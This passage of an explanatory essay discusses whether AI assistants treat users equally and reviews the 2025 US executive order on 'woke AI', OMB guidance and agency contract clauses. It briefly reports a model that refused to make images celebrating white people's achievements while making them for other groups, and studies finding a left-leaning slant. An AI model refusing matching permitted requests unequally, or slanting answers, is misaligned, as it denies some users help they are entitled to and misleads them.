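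One approach is to give users equal help even when the evidence for their positions is unequal. A user who asks for a climate-sceptical essay should get the same effort and courtesy as one who asks for the opposing essay, and the strongest case that doesn't misstate facts, perhaps with a short note on what climate scientists have found. The sceptical essay will be less convincing, but both users will have received the same honest attempt. However, this approach gives a company power to decide which questions are settled, and a company that treats too many as settled can pass off a slant as accuracy.

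### What the US government requires

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* requires them not to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

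OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, mostly turned this into a requirement for documents. Vendors must supply a policy on acceptable uses, a summary of the model and its tests, guidance for users, and a way for users to report violations. An agency can ask for more, including the results of tests with pairs of political prompts. Lawyers writing on Mondaq note that the guidance doesn't prohibit any particular model. But a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and, under the order, may have to pay for removing the model.

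Agencies had to update their policies by March 2026, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) applied the guidance to its own contracts by letter. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that in October the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them contract templates.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, softened its AI contract clause after Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies criticised the drafts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government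 can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that formal rulemaking will follow.

These requirements mainly concern the content of output. The order's two principles don't require a model to be equally accurate for users with different backgrounds, or to refuse them equally often. A few parts do bear on how users are treated. One of the order's examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made such images about people of other races, which is unequal help with matching requests. OMB's prompt pairs could detect the same fault in responses to political requests, and its guidance adds that agencies will sometimes need to compare a model's performance across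 languages. But a vendor could meet most of the paperwork requirements without checking whether its chatbot serves some users worse than others.

Supporters of the order can point to real failures, such as Gemini's historical pictures, and to the tests in which models leaned left. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. In the same study, prompting models to be more neutral increased users' trust. The order also does not apply to private customers, and a government has a good reason to want accurate tools for its own staff.

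Some critics think the policy is too weak. Hickok (2026) objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. Others worry that it is too strong. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) reports experts' concern that companies that want federal business may change the models they sell to everyone.

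The most serious objection is that the order itself isn't neutral. It names only one side's ideas as dogma, and its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of academic research as well as political slogans. A developer could reasonably wonder whether an accurate summary of that research would violate the order. OMB dropped the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle in its guidance, which helps, but a future administration could just as easily add a dogma of its choosing. A requirement to give equal help with opposing requests, as long as the answers remain accurate, would be harder to use against one side, and agencies could check it with the prompt pairs that the guidance already mentions.
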